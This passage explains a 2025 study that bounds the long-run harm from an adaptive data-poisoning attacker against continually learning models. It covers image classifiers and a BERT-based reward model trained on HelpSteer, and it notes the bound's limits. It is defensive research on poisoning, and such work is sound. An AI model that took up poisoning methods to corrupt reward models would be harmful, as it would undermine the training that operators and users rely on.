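All these certificates assume that the attacker submits false data before training begins. A service that keeps learning from feedback gives attackers a chance to watch the model and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study an attacker who knows the model's weights at every step and supplies each new data point with probability ε. They prove that the attacker's long-run average gain is at most

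$$\sup_{\theta,z}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[h(\theta')]-h(\theta)\Big)$$

where ℓ is the harm done by weights θ, $z$ is the attacker's next data point and θ′ holds the weights after the next update. The function $h$ can be anything the defender chooses, and it serves as an estimate of future harm. Over a long period, the increases and decreases in $h$ cancel, so only the average of ℓ remains. The defender looks for the $h$ that gives the lowest bound, and chooses a learning rate and a penalty on large weights that lower it further.

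Bose, Lessard and colleagues tested the bound on linear image classifiers when the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data, and none of their attacks did more harm than the bound allowed. They also applied it to a linear reward model that used features from BERT, an older language model, and was trained on HelpSteer, a dataset of scores for AI answers. Poorly chosen training settings gave a high bound and left the reward model vulnerable to actual attacks, while better settings lowered both the bound and the vulnerability.

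The image tests include a realistic 1% attack, a budget that few of the voting certificates reach. But the reward is linear, the same for all users, and learned from scores instead of pairwise choices. The bound also limits only average harm, so it can't guarantee that any particular user's preference will survive. An operator could at least calculate the bound for booking-site comparisons alone, since the framework lets the defender choose which data to measure harm on.
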